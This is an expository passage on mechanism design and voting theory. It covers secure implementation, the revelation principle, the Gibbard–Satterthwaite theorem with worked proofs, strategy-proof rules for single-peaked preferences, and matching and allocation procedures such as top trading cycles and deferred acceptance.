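Some useful functions qualify. Suppose Ada and Ben share an office and report their ideal temperatures, and the thermostat is set to the average. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between the temperature and their own ideal, and pays the square of the gap between the temperature and the other's reported ideal. If Ada's ideal is 18 and Ben reports 22, reporting 18 makes the temperature 20 and her total loss, including the payment, 4 + 4 = 8. If she reports 16 or 20, her total loss is 10. Her total loss is lowest when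 the temperature is midway between her ideal and Ben's report, and only a truthful report produces that temperature. Truthful reporting is therefore each person's only best reply to any report by the other, so it is the only Nash equilibrium.

Yes-or-no decisions lack this property. Suppose two residents would each gain 10 from a bridge after paying their share of the cost, and the town builds it if the reported gains add up to more than zero. If both report a loss of 30, neither can get the bridge built by switching to the truth, because 10 − 30 is negative. Switching wouldn't change what either pays, since under a strategy-proof rule a resident's own report can affect her payment only through the decision. Both lies are therefore best replies, and the town doesn't build a bridge that both residents want. Saijo and colleagues proved that in such cases no mechanism can securely implement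 a rule that always makes the choice with the larger total value. The results are worse without payments. When voters choose a point on a line and each has a single ideal point, any securely implementable function lets one voter dictate among the outcomes it can select.

Laboratory studies had already found that few people bid their true values in second-price auctions. In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Cason and colleagues tested whether multiple equilibria are part of the explanation by comparing two strategy-proof mechanisms, one with many Nash equilibria and one with a single equilibrium. According to Saijo and Yamato's *Secure Implementation* (2009), participants chose dominant strategies significantly less often in the first mechanism, which is not secure. The theory would suggest this result, but the difference could also arise because people make more mistakes when mistakes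 don't lower their payoff. Every misreport lowers the payoff in the thermostat example, while Ada loses nothing by bidding 0 against a bid of 20.

### Counting on the best equilibrium

A designer may also assume that the agents will play the equilibrium she wants. Under this assumption, the revelation principle for Bayesian Nash equilibrium holds in every environment. Whitmeyer proved the converse, that the principle holds in every environment only if she makes this assumption. In his model, the designer assigns each mechanism a value based on the set of payoffs she could get in its equilibria. This value lies between the worst payoff and the best, and varies continuously with the set.

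In his coordination example, each of two agents is of type 0 or type 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer gets 10 if both tell the truth, 4 if both lie and 1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria. In every other equilibrium, each agent lies half the time, and the designer's expected payoff is 10/4 + 4/4 + 1/2 = 4. Her possible equilibrium payoffs are therefore 10 and 4.

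The designer can add a message C for each agent, with payoffs that make C strictly better than any lie and, once nobody lies, make the truth strictly better than C. Truthful reporting is then the only equilibrium, and the designer gets 10 for certain. A direct mechanism cannot guarantee 10, because getting 10 requires a different outcome for every type profile, which uses all the reports and leaves none to serve as C. A designer who gives any weight to the equilibrium worth 4 therefore prefers the indirect mechanism.

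The revelation principle can fail when the agents know the probability distribution over types but the designer doesn't, no matter how optimistic she is about which equilibrium they will play. If at least two agents have two or more types each, and she considers more than one distribution possible, there are environments in which truthful direct mechanisms do worse than other mechanisms. For an optimistic designer, the principle holds again if the agents also report the distribution.

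Unrestricted payments almost entirely remove the problem of unwanted equilibria when types are independent and each agent's payoff is her own value for the outcome minus what she pays. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, Whitmeyer constructs a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is the only equilibrium and the designer's payoff is arbitrarily close to the original. The construction starts from a direct mechanism in which each agent strictly prefers to report truthfully if the others do, and adds bets between the agents. For example, if Ada and Ben each have two equally likely types, Ada wins a sum from Ben if their reports match and loses the same sum to him if they differ.

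If Ben is truthful, Ada's expected payoff from the bet is zero whatever she reports, so the bet does not change her incentives. If he reported one type more than half the time, she would favour that report too, and he would want to switch. So when the stakes are large enough, each agent must report each type about half the time in any equilibrium. Ada then faces almost the same mix of reports as if Ben were truthful, so truthful reporting is strictly best for her, and the same reasoning applies to Ben.

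But with the bets, truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. If Ben always reported type 1, Ada would do best to report type 1 too, whatever her own type. The designer also has to know the probabilities of the types to set the bets, which she would not need to know if truthful reporting were dominant.

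## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Five people choose among three candidates, a, b and c, by plurality. Each person votes for one candidate, the one with the most votes wins, and ties are broken alphabetically. Two voters have the ranking abc (a first, b second, c third), two have bac, and the fifth has cba. If all five vote for their favourites, a and b get two votes each and a wins the tie. The fifth voter prefers b to a, and by voting for b instead of c she makes b win by three votes to two. Plurality is therefore not strategy-proof.

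Her lie arguably improves the result, since three of the five voters prefer b to a. But Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe several problems with strategic voting. Voters spend effort working out how others will vote, and those who are badly informed cast less effective votes. If everyone expects a well-liked candidate to do poorly, nobody votes for her, and the count doesn't show how popular she was.

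Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that strategic voting is not limited to plurality rule. If voters can rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences.

### The statement

Let A be a finite set of outcomes, and let each agent's type be a strict ranking of A, meaning a ranking without ties. Every strict ranking is possible for every agent. A social choice function f is dictatorial if there is one agent, the dictator, whose highest-ranked attainable outcome f always selects. An outcome is attainable if f selects it for at least one type profile. The theorem is:

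If f has at least three attainable outcomes, f is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial.

A dictatorial rule is strategy-proof because the dictator gets her favourite by telling the truth, and nobody else's report has any effect. The other direction of the theorem is harder to prove.

If f is strategy-proof, we can delete unattainable outcomes from every ranking and assume that f selects each outcome in A for some profile. Suppose Ada changes her report only by moving unattainable outcomes up or down, and the result changes from x to y. Both of her rankings order x and y in the same way, so if one were her true ranking, she would gain by reporting the other. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the result cannot change.

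### Monotonicity and unanimity

Monotonicity requires that if f selects a, it still selects a after some agents change their rankings, as long as every outcome each of them ranked below a is still below a.

Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, derives this from strategy-proofness by changing one agent's ranking at a time. Suppose Ada's change moved the result from a to b. She must have preferred a to b under her old ranking, or she would have gained by reporting the new one. By assumption, b is still below a in the new ranking. But then, if the new ranking were her true one, she would gain by reporting the old one. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the result cannot change.

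Unanimity means that f selects a whenever everyone ranks a first. Since a is attainable, f selects it for some profile. If every agent then switches to a ranking with a at the top, everything that was below a is still below it, so by monotonicity f still selects a.

It also follows that f never selects b if everyone prefers a to b. Suppose it did. Move a to the top of every ranking. Since a was already above b, whatever was below b is still below it, and by monotonicity f still selects b. But everyone now ranks a first, so by unanimity f must select a.

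### Two voters and three outcomes

Suppose Ada and Ben are the only agents, and a, b and c the only outcomes. Let Ada report abc and Ben bac. Both prefer a to c, so f selects a or b. Suppose it selects a. Ada then gets a whenever she ranks it first, as four steps show:

1. While Ada reports abc, no report by Ben can lead to b. If one did, Ben would submit it when his true ranking was bac, and would get b instead of a.
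2. Let Ben report bca. The result is not b, by step 1, and it is not c, because both agents prefer b to c. So f selects a.
3. Ben now ranks a last, so there is nothing below a in his ranking. By monotonicity, he can switch to any other ranking and f still selects a.
4. Ada can switch from abc to acb, because b and c are still below a. So f selects a whenever Ada ranks it first, whatever Ben reports.

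Now let Ada report cab and Ben bca. The result is not a, because both prefer c to a. It is not b either, because Ada prefers a to b and could get a by ranking it first. So f selects c, and by monotonicity it still selects c if Ada switches to cba. The four steps started from this situation with a and c exchanged, so the same steps show that Ada gets c whenever she ranks it first.

Exchanging b and c throughout the last paragraph proves the same for b, so Ada is the dictator. If f had selected b in the original profile, the same argument with the agents' roles exchanged would have shown that Ben is the dictator.

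The proof also works with more than three outcomes. The additional outcomes go below a, b and c in every ranking, except that in step 2 Ben puts a at the bottom. Any of them can then take the place of c.

### More voters

Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, extends the two-voter result by merging two voters into one. Let f be a strategy-proof choice function for Ada, Ben and Clara that selects any alternative all three rank first. Let g be the two-voter function obtained from f by making Ada and Ben submit the same ranking. If everyone ranks a first, g selects a, because f does. The function g is also strategy-proof. If the merged pair lies, we can treat the lie as two switches to the false ranking, Ada's and then Ben's. Because f is strategy-proof, neither switch leads to a better outcome by their shared true ranking. By the two-voter result, g therefore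 has a dictator, either Clara or the merged pair.

Suppose the dictator is Clara, and her favourite is a. Then f selects a whenever Ada and Ben agree. Suppose f selected b when they disagreed. Ada could get a by copying Ben's ranking, so she must prefer b to a. But if Ben had Ada's ranking, f would select a, and he could get b by reporting the ranking he has now, so someone with Ada's ranking must prefer a to b. This is a contradiction, so Clara dictates f as well.

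Suppose instead that the merged pair is the dictator. If we fix Clara's ranking, f is a strategy-proof function of Ada's and Ben's reports. It is also unanimous, because if both rank a first, Ben can obtain a by copying Ada's ranking, so f must already choose a. Therefore one of them is the dictator for that ranking of Clara's.

It remains to show that Clara's ranking cannot determine whether Ada or Ben is the dictator. Suppose Ada dictates when Clara reports P and Ben dictates when she reports P′. The two rankings differ, so there are outcomes a and b such that P puts a above b and P′ puts b above a. Let Ada rank b first and Ben rank a first. If Clara's true ranking is P, reporting it gives b, while reporting P′ gives a, which she prefers. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the same person dictates whatever Clara reports. Adding voters one at a time in this way proves the theorem for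 any number of voters.

### Why a cleverer mechanism does not help

The theorem is about functions of reported rankings, but by the revelation principle any function that some mechanism implements in dominant strategies is strategy-proof. Such a function is therefore dictatorial if it has at least three attainable outcomes, whatever the mechanism asks the agents to do. Korpela (2011), in *Four Essays on Implementation Theory*, regards the revelation principle as bad news here because it means that indirect mechanisms cannot get around the theorem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, had proved the result for games in general, with voting as a special case.

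Voting in turn does not guarantee every voter a dominant strategy either. Suppose the five voters in the plurality example vote publicly, one after another. The last voter has a dominant strategy because she sees the other four votes first. The fourth voter may not have one, because her best vote can depend on how the last voter plans to respond, which she cannot see. Suppose a, b and c have one vote each and the fourth voter's ranking is cba. If the last voter will vote for c in any case, the fourth voter should vote for c, which then wins. But the last voter might plan to vote for a if the fourth voter chooses c, and for b if she chooses b. Then voting for c leads to a tie that a wins, and voting for b makes b win, so the fourth voter should vote for b.

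### Two outcomes

Majority rule is strategy-proof when there are only two outcomes, a and b. A vote for a can change the result only from b to a, so nobody gains by voting against her own preference. More generally, a function with two attainable outcomes is strategy-proof if moving an outcome up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

With more than two candidates, someone has to decide which two go on the ballot. If that choice depends on the voters' rankings, the whole procedure has three or more attainable outcomes and the theorem applies again. For example, a runoff between the two candidates with the most first-place votes is open to manipulation.

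### Lotteries

A designer could also use a random rule. Whether a voter prefers b for certain to a coin toss between a and c depends on how strongly she feels, which her ranking does not show. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, therefore called a random rule strategy-proof only if honest voting maximises a voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking. He proved that every such rule is a lottery over unilateral rules, under which only one voter's ballot counts, and duple rules, under which only two outcomes are possible.

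Some voting rules that use chance are strategy-proof. One is random dictatorship, which draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them, but it may draw two candidates whom everyone ranks below a third. If there are at least three outcomes, the only strategy-proof rules that never select an outcome everyone ranks below another are random dictatorships, in which voters can have unequal chances of being drawn.

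In the plurality example, random dictatorship with equal chances elects a and b with probability 40% each and c with probability 20%. If the fifth voter voted for b, she would shift 20 percentage points of probability from her favourite, c, to her second choice, b, so she has no reason to lie.

But random dictatorship can miss good compromises. Suppose a, b and c are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Ada and 0, 9 and 10 to Ben. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected payoff of 5, while b would give each 9. Gibbard proved that with three or more outcomes, a strategy-proof rule that always avoids such losses must have a fixed dictator. He judged the whole class "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions, but Conitzer and Walsh call some of these rules "perhaps not entirely unreasonable".

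### Restricted preferences

The proof assumes that agents may have any ranking. If the designer knows that some rankings do not occur, there may be strategy-proof functions without a dictator. This is the case when voters choose a point on a line and each prefers points closer to her ideal. Payments also restrict the possible rankings, since everyone prefers more money to less.

However, excluding some rankings does not always avoid dictatorship. Sen observes that the proof only needs, for every ordered pair of outcomes, one possible ranking with the first outcome on top and the second next. With four outcomes, 12 of the 24 rankings can be enough to make every unanimous strategy-proof function dictatorial, and with ten outcomes, 90 of the 3,628,800 can be. In *Dictatorial Domains*, Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999) reached the same conclusion for what they call linked domains, and described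 the link between strategy-proofness and dictatorship as far more robust than the original theorem suggests.

The voters' actual preferences must also satisfy the restriction. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a designer who rejects ballots that do not fit the expected pattern only forces the voters who cast them to lie.

### What the planner would have to know

A planner who knew everyone's preferences could choose the right outcome. If she knew only that everyone ranks c last, she could hold a majority vote between a and b. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how little information a planner needs to escape a related impossibility. Instead of voting by rankings, it concerns a group that can keep or change the status quo and whose members can pay one another. In this setting, no mechanism with dominant strategies always selects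 the alternative with the highest total value, leaves nobody worse off than under the status quo and never needs outside money.

Nakamura assumes that someone has information about the surplus S, the largest total gain the members could make by leaving the status quo. For a group of n members, it is enough to know a number r such that S is either zero or between (n − 1)r/n and r.

For example, two landowners dispute a boundary. One settlement is worth 90 to the first owner and costs the second 10, and no other settlement has a higher total value, so S is 80. A mediator who has studied land records and crop yields announces r = 100, which is valid because 80 lies between 50 and 100. Both owners report their values. The settlement with the highest reported total takes effect if that total is at least r/2, and each owner then receives the other's reported value minus r/2. The first owner pays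 60 and the second receives 40, so each ends up 30 better off, and the remaining 20 goes to neither owner.

Honesty is a dominant strategy because each owner's gain from a settlement is its total value minus 50, and the mechanism makes that total as large as possible whenever a change is worthwhile. It stays dominant even if the mediator gets r wrong, but the results may then be bad:

| Announced r | Settlement | Gain of each owner | Money left over |
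|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | yes | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | yes | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | yes | 50 | −20 |

Nakamura proved that the range cannot be widened. Truthful reporting and the other requirements fix each owner's gain at S − r/2. If S were positive but below r/2, both owners would lose from the efficient settlement. If S were above r, their gains would add up to more than the surplus. The range has width r/n, so it narrows as the number of members grows.

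If no money may leave the group either, and there are at least three alternatives, counting the status quo, the planner has to know the exact value of any positive surplus. She still does not need to know who gains how much, or which alternative is best.

### How often voters can manipulate, and how easily

The theorem guarantees only that some voter could gain by lying in at least one profile, so it doesn't show how common such profiles are. They are not rare in very small elections. For example, three voters and three candidates give 216 possible profiles, and under plurality with the alphabetical tie-break, at least one voter can gain by lying in 36 of them, or one in six. This happens only when all three voters have different favourites, so that a wins the tie, and the supporter of b or of c ranks a last.

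In large electorates a single vote seldom matters. As Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel note in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), the share of manipulable profiles has to fall to some extent as the number of voters grows. The open question was whether it could fall exponentially. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved that it cannot. Let n voters choose among k ≥ 3 candidates, with all rankings equally likely, and suppose that one would have to change a rule's result in at least a share ε of all profiles to make it strategy-proof. Then the share of profiles that some voter can manipulate is at least

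ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

The bound rules out an exponential decline, but it is too small to be useful in practice. For 1,000 voters, three candidates and ε = 0.1, it is below 10⁻³³³. Mossel and Rácz say that the bound is not tight and that they did not try to optimise it. It also assumes that voters' rankings are uniformly random, which real rankings are not.

The difficulty of working out a successful lie gives voting rules only limited protection. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that finding such a lie is NP-hard under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, but their result concerns the worst case as the number of candidates grows. With four candidates, a voter who knows the other ballots can try all 24 rankings. Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of candidates m only as 1.62ᵐ, about 15,500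 for 20 candidates, and report that it often found manipulations quickly even with hundreds of candidates. Mossel and Rácz's result also implies that a randomly chosen voter who shuffles four adjacent candidates at random succeeds with a probability again at least polynomial.

Every reasonable voting rule is manipulable, but some give a liar much more power than others. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) measured this power in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* by asking how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need, in the worst case, to do at least as well as with her best lie. The number is two in the plurality example, because one extra vote for c produces a three-way tie that a wins, and a second elects c.

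With n voters, the number of extra honest ballots needed to guarantee a result as good as the best lie is (n − 1)/2, rounded up, under plurality and n − 1 under instant runoff. For 10,001 voters, that is 5,000 and 10,000 ballots. Under the Borda count with m candidates, where a candidate gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on, the number is m − 2 however many people vote, so two extra honest ballots are always enough with four candidates. Berker and colleagues proved that no rule that treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win in some profile can guarantee a number below m − 2 for electorates of every size.

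## Truthful rules for restricted preferences without payments

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that agents may rank the outcomes in any order, but in many decisions some rankings are implausible. A politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% is unlikely to rank 70% second and 40% third. A tenant choosing a room cares which room she gets, but not who gets the others. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, list three kinds of problem that have attractive strategy-proof rules: choices on a line, the allocation of objects, and decisions with payments. The first two don't require payments.

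### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose the outcomes lie on a line, like tax rates or thermostat settings. An agent's preferences are single-peaked if she has one favourite outcome, her peak, and prefers outcome y to outcome z whenever y lies between her peak and z. The definition doesn't restrict how she compares outcomes on opposite sides of her peak, so an agent with a peak of 20 may prefer 50 to 10. Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948.

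With m outcomes on a line, 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings are single-peaked, because the last-placed outcome must be one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last must be one of the two ends of what remains, and so on. For ten outcomes this gives 512 rankings, although 90 rankings can be enough to force dictatorship. Those 90 include every possible pair of first and second choices, while single-peaked preferences allow only a neighbour of the peak to come second.

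Under the median rule, an odd number of agents report their peaks, and the middle peak is the outcome. If Ada, Ben and Clara have peaks of 20, 60 and 90, the outcome is 60, which is Ben's peak, so he has no reason to lie. Ada can change the outcome only by reporting more than 60, and Clara only by reporting less than 60, and either change moves the outcome further from the peak of the agent who lied. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of agents, so the median rule is strategy-proof.

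The median also beats every other outcome in a pairwise majority vote. Ben and Clara both prefer 60 to anything lower, and Ada and Ben both prefer it to anything higher. An outcome that wins every such vote is called a Condorcet winner.

### Phantom votes

Hervé Moulin found all the other well-behaved rules in 1980. Take n agents with peaks τ₁, …, τₙ and fix n − 1 numbers α₁, …, αₙ₋₁ in advance. These numbers are "phantom" votes, and the rule selects

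f(τ) = median(τ₁, …, τₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁).

Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, state the theorem that a rule for single-peaked preferences is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous if and only if it has this form for some choice of phantoms. A rule is efficient if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody than the one it chooses, and anonymous if its outcome does not depend on who submitted which report.

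These rules are strategy-proof. For an agent Ada, the other agents' reported peaks and the phantoms make up 2n − 2 numbers. Let p and q be the middle two, with p ≤ q. If Ada reports a number between p and q, her report is the median. If she reports less than p, the median is p, and if she reports more than q, it is q. Her menu is therefore the interval from p to q, which her report cannot change. A truthful report gives her the point of the interval nearest her peak, which is the best one for her because her preferences are single-peaked.

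The converse depends on a property that *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses to describe all strategy-proof rules on a line. Under such a rule, if the result x is above Ada's report r, she can lower her report to the bottom of the scale without changing the result. If the result fell to y, an agent with peak r whose single-peaked preferences rank y above x would gain by making the lower report. If the result rose, an agent whose peak is at the bottom would gain by reporting r. Similarly, an agent whose report is above the result can raise it to the top of the scale without changing the result.

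With two agents, let α be the result when one reports 0 and the other 100. Efficiency keeps the result between the two peaks or at one of them. If it lies strictly between them, the agents can move their reports to 0 and 100 without changing it, so it equals α. If it equals the lower peak, α cannot be higher than that peak, since an agent with a peak of 0 would gain by reporting the lower peak instead. The case of the higher peak is symmetric, so the result is always the median of the two peaks and α. With more agents, each phantom is the result when some number of them report 100 and the rest report 0.

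The rule depends on where the phantoms are placed. With three agents, putting both phantoms at 0 selects the lowest peak. If the designer gives up efficiency, she may use n + 1 phantoms. Four phantoms at 50 outnumber the three agents, so the outcome is 50 whatever the agents report.

### Three experts and the mean

Suppose Ada, Ben and Clara are experts who each report a number from 0 to 100, and a committee adopts the mean. Their preferences are again single-peaked, with peaks of 20, 60 and 90. Honest reports would give a mean of 56.7, which is too low for Clara. She would need to report 190 to bring the mean to 90, so she reports 100, the highest number allowed. Ada wants a lower result and reports 0. Ben then reports 80, because (0 + 80 + 100)/3 = 60.

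These reports form a Nash equilibrium, because Ben has his favourite result, Ada cannot report lower and Clara cannot report higher. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that all equilibria of the mean, or of any weighted average, have the same result, which is a median of the peaks and some fixed numbers. For three experts with equal weights, the fixed numbers are 33.3 and 66.7, the means when one or two experts report 100 and the rest report 0. The median of 20, 33.3, 60, 66.7 and 90 is 60. If Ben's peak were 70, he would report 100 and the mean would be 66.7, which is also the median.

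The committee can therefore ask the experts for their peaks and choose the median of those peaks and the two phantoms. If the experts report honestly, this gives the equilibrium result of the original procedure. Replacing a procedure with direct reports can fail when the procedure relies on Nash equilibrium, but according to Novikov, it works here because of a theorem by Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin. By that theorem, any social choice function that some mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium is strategy-proof if the domain is sufficiently rich, as is the domain of all single-peaked rankings of a finite line.

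The same holds for many rules besides the mean. Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, considered all continuous, anonymous rules that can produce any point on the scale and whose result rises whenever someone raises her report. Under every such rule, the only Nash outcome is the median of the peaks and n − 1 phantoms. A committee therefore cannot use any of these rules to get the average of self-interested experts' true opinions.

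Under the mean, Ben has to know what the others will report. The median with phantoms removes that need but has unwanted equilibria. For example, if all three report 40, the result is 40 and no one can change it alone. The mean has only one equilibrium result, and Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, found that its equilibrium is also stable.

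Renault and Trannoy were interested in the mean because it protects minorities. In Ontario, households could choose whether their property taxes went to public or Catholic school boards, so the money was divided according to a weighted average of their choices. Suppose ten households pay equal taxes, and six want all the money to go to public schools while four want it all to go to Catholic schools. Majority voting gives the Catholic schools nothing. The mean gives them 40%, and no household gains by voting differently. The median with nine phantoms at 10%, 20%, …, 90% also gives 40%. Jennings and colleagues proved that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this sense.

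### Dividing a fixed amount

Three workers have agreed to share a 10-hour job at a fixed hourly wage. Ada would like to work 2 hours, Ben 5 and Clara 9, and each prefers amounts closer to their ideal. So their preferences over their own shares are single-peaked, but the shares must add up to 10.

The uniform rule sets a common limit λ, chosen so that the shares add up to the total. If the ideals add up to more than the total, everyone gets the smaller of her ideal and λ. If they add up to less, everyone gets the larger of the two. Here λ is 4, so Ada gets 2 hours and Ben and Clara get 4 each. If the job took 21 hours, λ would be 6, and they would work 6, 6 and 9 hours.

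Suppose Clara considers lying about the 10-hour job. Any report of 4 or more gives her 4 hours. A report between 2.5 and 4 gives her what she reports, and a lower report gives her 2.5, because the reported ideals then add up to less than 10 and λ becomes a minimum. Her menu is the interval from 2.5 to 4, and reporting truthfully gives her the point in it nearest her ideal. This is the same argument as for the median with phantoms, and it works for every agent and every total.

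Dividing the hours in proportion to the reports is not strategy-proof. If the others report honestly, Ben gets 3.1 hours by reporting honestly and 4.8 by reporting 10. If nobody may report more than 10, Ben and Clara both report 10 in equilibrium, and Ada reports 5 to get her 2 hours. The shares are then 2, 4 and 4, as under the uniform rule. Novikov writes that the control theorists of Burkov's school obtained this equivalence for a class of allocation procedures.

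Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that the uniform rule is the only strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous way to divide a fixed amount. Without anonymity, a rule can respect seniority. Suppose Ben is guaranteed 6 hours and the others 2 each. If Ben takes only 5 and Ada takes 2, the unused hour raises Clara's share to 3. *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2023) shows that a large family of division rules, including the uniform rule, is obviously strategy-proof, a stricter standard that the median rule does not meet.

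### Allocating objects

Ada, Ben and Clara are now to have one room each. There are six possible allocations, but each person is indifferent between the two that give her the same room, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply. Their rankings are:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | room 2 | room 3 | room 1 |
| Ben | room 3 | room 1 | room 2 |
| Clara | room 2 | room 1 | room 3 |

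Serial dictatorship lets people choose in a fixed order, each taking her favourite of the rooms that remain. If the order is Ada, Ben, Clara, they get rooms 2, 3 and 1. The rule is strategy-proof because each person's menu is the set of rooms that earlier choosers left, which her own report cannot affect. Unlike a dictator in a vote, Ada chooses only her own room. A designer who dislikes the advantage of going first can draw the order at random.

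Serial dictatorship can make someone worse off if people already own rooms. Top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974, avoids this. In each round, everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining room. At least one cycle must form, possibly of one person pointing to themselves. Everyone in a cycle takes that room and leaves, and the others start another round.

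In the example, Ada points to Ben, Ben to Clara and Clara to Ben. Ben and Clara swap rooms and leave, and Ada keeps room 1, her last choice. She cannot do better by lying, because Ben and Clara point to each other whatever she reports. If Clara had liked room 1 best, all three would have formed a cycle and received their favourites.

The general argument follows one person, Ada, through the rounds. She can join a cycle only by pointing to someone from whom a chain of pointing leads back to her. The people in that chain stay as long as she does, because each one's favourite remains available. So any room she could have had in an earlier round is still there when she leaves, and an honest report then gives her the best room available. She cannot stop rooms from leaving in other people's cycles, since those cycles form without her.

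Under Top Trading Cycles, nobody ends up with a room worse than her own, because she never has to point to one. *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) lists this property alongside efficiency and strategy-proofness. It compares the rule with the Crawler, which has all three properties when preferences are single-peaked and the objects lie on a line, like work shifts ordered by time of day. Under the Crawler, people who like their current shift best keep it, neighbours who prefer each other's shifts swap, and the process repeats.

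### Matching two sides

When doctors apply to hospitals, the hospitals have preferences too. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got, and nobody would rather be unmatched. In 1962 David Gale and Shapley showed that a procedure called deferred acceptance finds a stable matching. Each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital, if it has one post, keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. Rejected doctors apply to the next hospital on their lists, and a hospital may drop the doctor it is holding for one it prefers. The process ends when no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply.

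The result is stable. If a doctor prefers some hospital to her own, that hospital has already turned her down, and since then it can only have replaced its doctor with one it prefers.

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the doctors. Because hospitals hold applicants only provisionally, a doctor who applies to her favourite hospital first does not lose her chance elsewhere. The proof uses the known result that, for any given set of reports, the same doctors are left without a post in every stable matching.

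Suppose Ada's honest list gets her something worse than City Hospital, but some lie gets her City. The matching that followed her lie would also be stable if she listed only City, because she has the only post she asks for. If she instead submitted her honest list with everything below City crossed out, the process would run as before until City rejected her, and she would end up without a post. This matching is also stable for the list that names only City, because City has turned her down. With the same reports, Ada would then have a post in one stable matching and none in another, which contradicts the known fact that the same applicants get posts in every stable matching.

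The hospitals can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Ada prefers City to Lake and Ben prefers Lake to City, while City prefers Ben and Lake prefers Ada. If everyone is honest, Ada goes to City and Ben to Lake. But City can claim it would rather leave its post empty than hire Ada. She then applies to Lake, which drops Ben for her, and Ben goes to City.

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no other stable rule avoids this problem, and the same four participants are enough to show it. With honest reports there are two stable matchings, one giving both doctors their favourites and the other giving both hospitals theirs. Whichever one a rule selects, someone can gain by lying. If it selects the doctors' favourites, City can report that Ada is unacceptable, and the only stable matching left is the one City prefers. If it selects the hospitals' favourites, Ada can report that Lake is unacceptable, and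 the only stable matching left is the one she prefers.

Roth's result matters less when one side has no private preferences. If the law ranks applicants to a school by distance and siblings, only the students have preferences to misreport, and student-proposing deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for them. *Designing Matching Mechanisms under Constraints* (Kojima, Tamura and Yokoo, 2014) proves the same guarantee for applicants in a generalised version where hospitals face limits on how doctors are distributed, provided that the hospitals' preferences and the limits satisfy a form of discrete concavity.

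### Which preferences allow truthful rules

A rule for collective choices is strategy-proof if every possible profile has a Condorcet winner and the rule selects it. If the winner is a and Ada prefers b, a majority that excludes her prefers a to b. That majority remains whatever she reports, so she cannot make b the winner. Elkind and colleagues cite a theorem by Campbell and Kelly for an odd number of voters. If the domain consists of all profiles with a Condorcet winner, selecting that winner is the only strategy-proof rule that is not dictatorial and can select every outcome.

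Smaller domains allow more strategy-proof rules. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for any two outcomes, support switches from one to the other at most once along the line. For example, voters ordered by income have single-crossing preferences over taxes if, whenever a voter prefers the higher of two taxes, every poorer voter does too. Alejandro Saporiti proved in 2009 that, for single-crossing preferences, the only strategy-proof, anonymous and unanimous rules are again medians with phantoms, with each phantom at some possible voter's favourite outcome.

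Strategy-proof rules can be very limited even when the alternatives lie on a line. Suppose a town has to place a polluting factory along a road, and each resident wants it as far from her home as possible. Her preferences then have a single low point instead of a peak, and every strategy-proof rule chooses between at most two locations, the ends of the road.

Taking the median separately on each of several dimensions is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked and separable and any combination of results is feasible. A fixed budget can violate the last condition. Suppose three people divide a budget of 100 among roads, parks and schools, and their ideal budgets are (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50). The median for each item is 50, so the medians add up to 150, which exceeds the budget.

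Shurojit Chatterji, Remzi Sanver and Arunava Sen came closest to a general answer in 2013. They looked for domains with a strategy-proof rule that is anonymous, respects unanimity and depends only on the voters' favourites. They proved that when the number of voters is even and the domain satisfies a richness condition, such a rule exists only if preferences are "semi-single-peaked", a weaker form of single-peakedness on a tree (a network without loops). Conversely, every semi-single-peaked domain has such a rule.

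In 2018, Clemens Puppe characterized single-peaked domains among those where majority preferences never form a cycle. The single-peaked domain on a given line is the only such domain in which every outcome is ranked first in some ranking, two rankings are exact opposites, and any two rankings are connected through intermediate ones.

The designer has to know the line before the vote. If she inferred it from the ballots, a voter could change the line by changing her ballot, and the argument that honesty is best would no longer hold.

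## Truthful rules with payments

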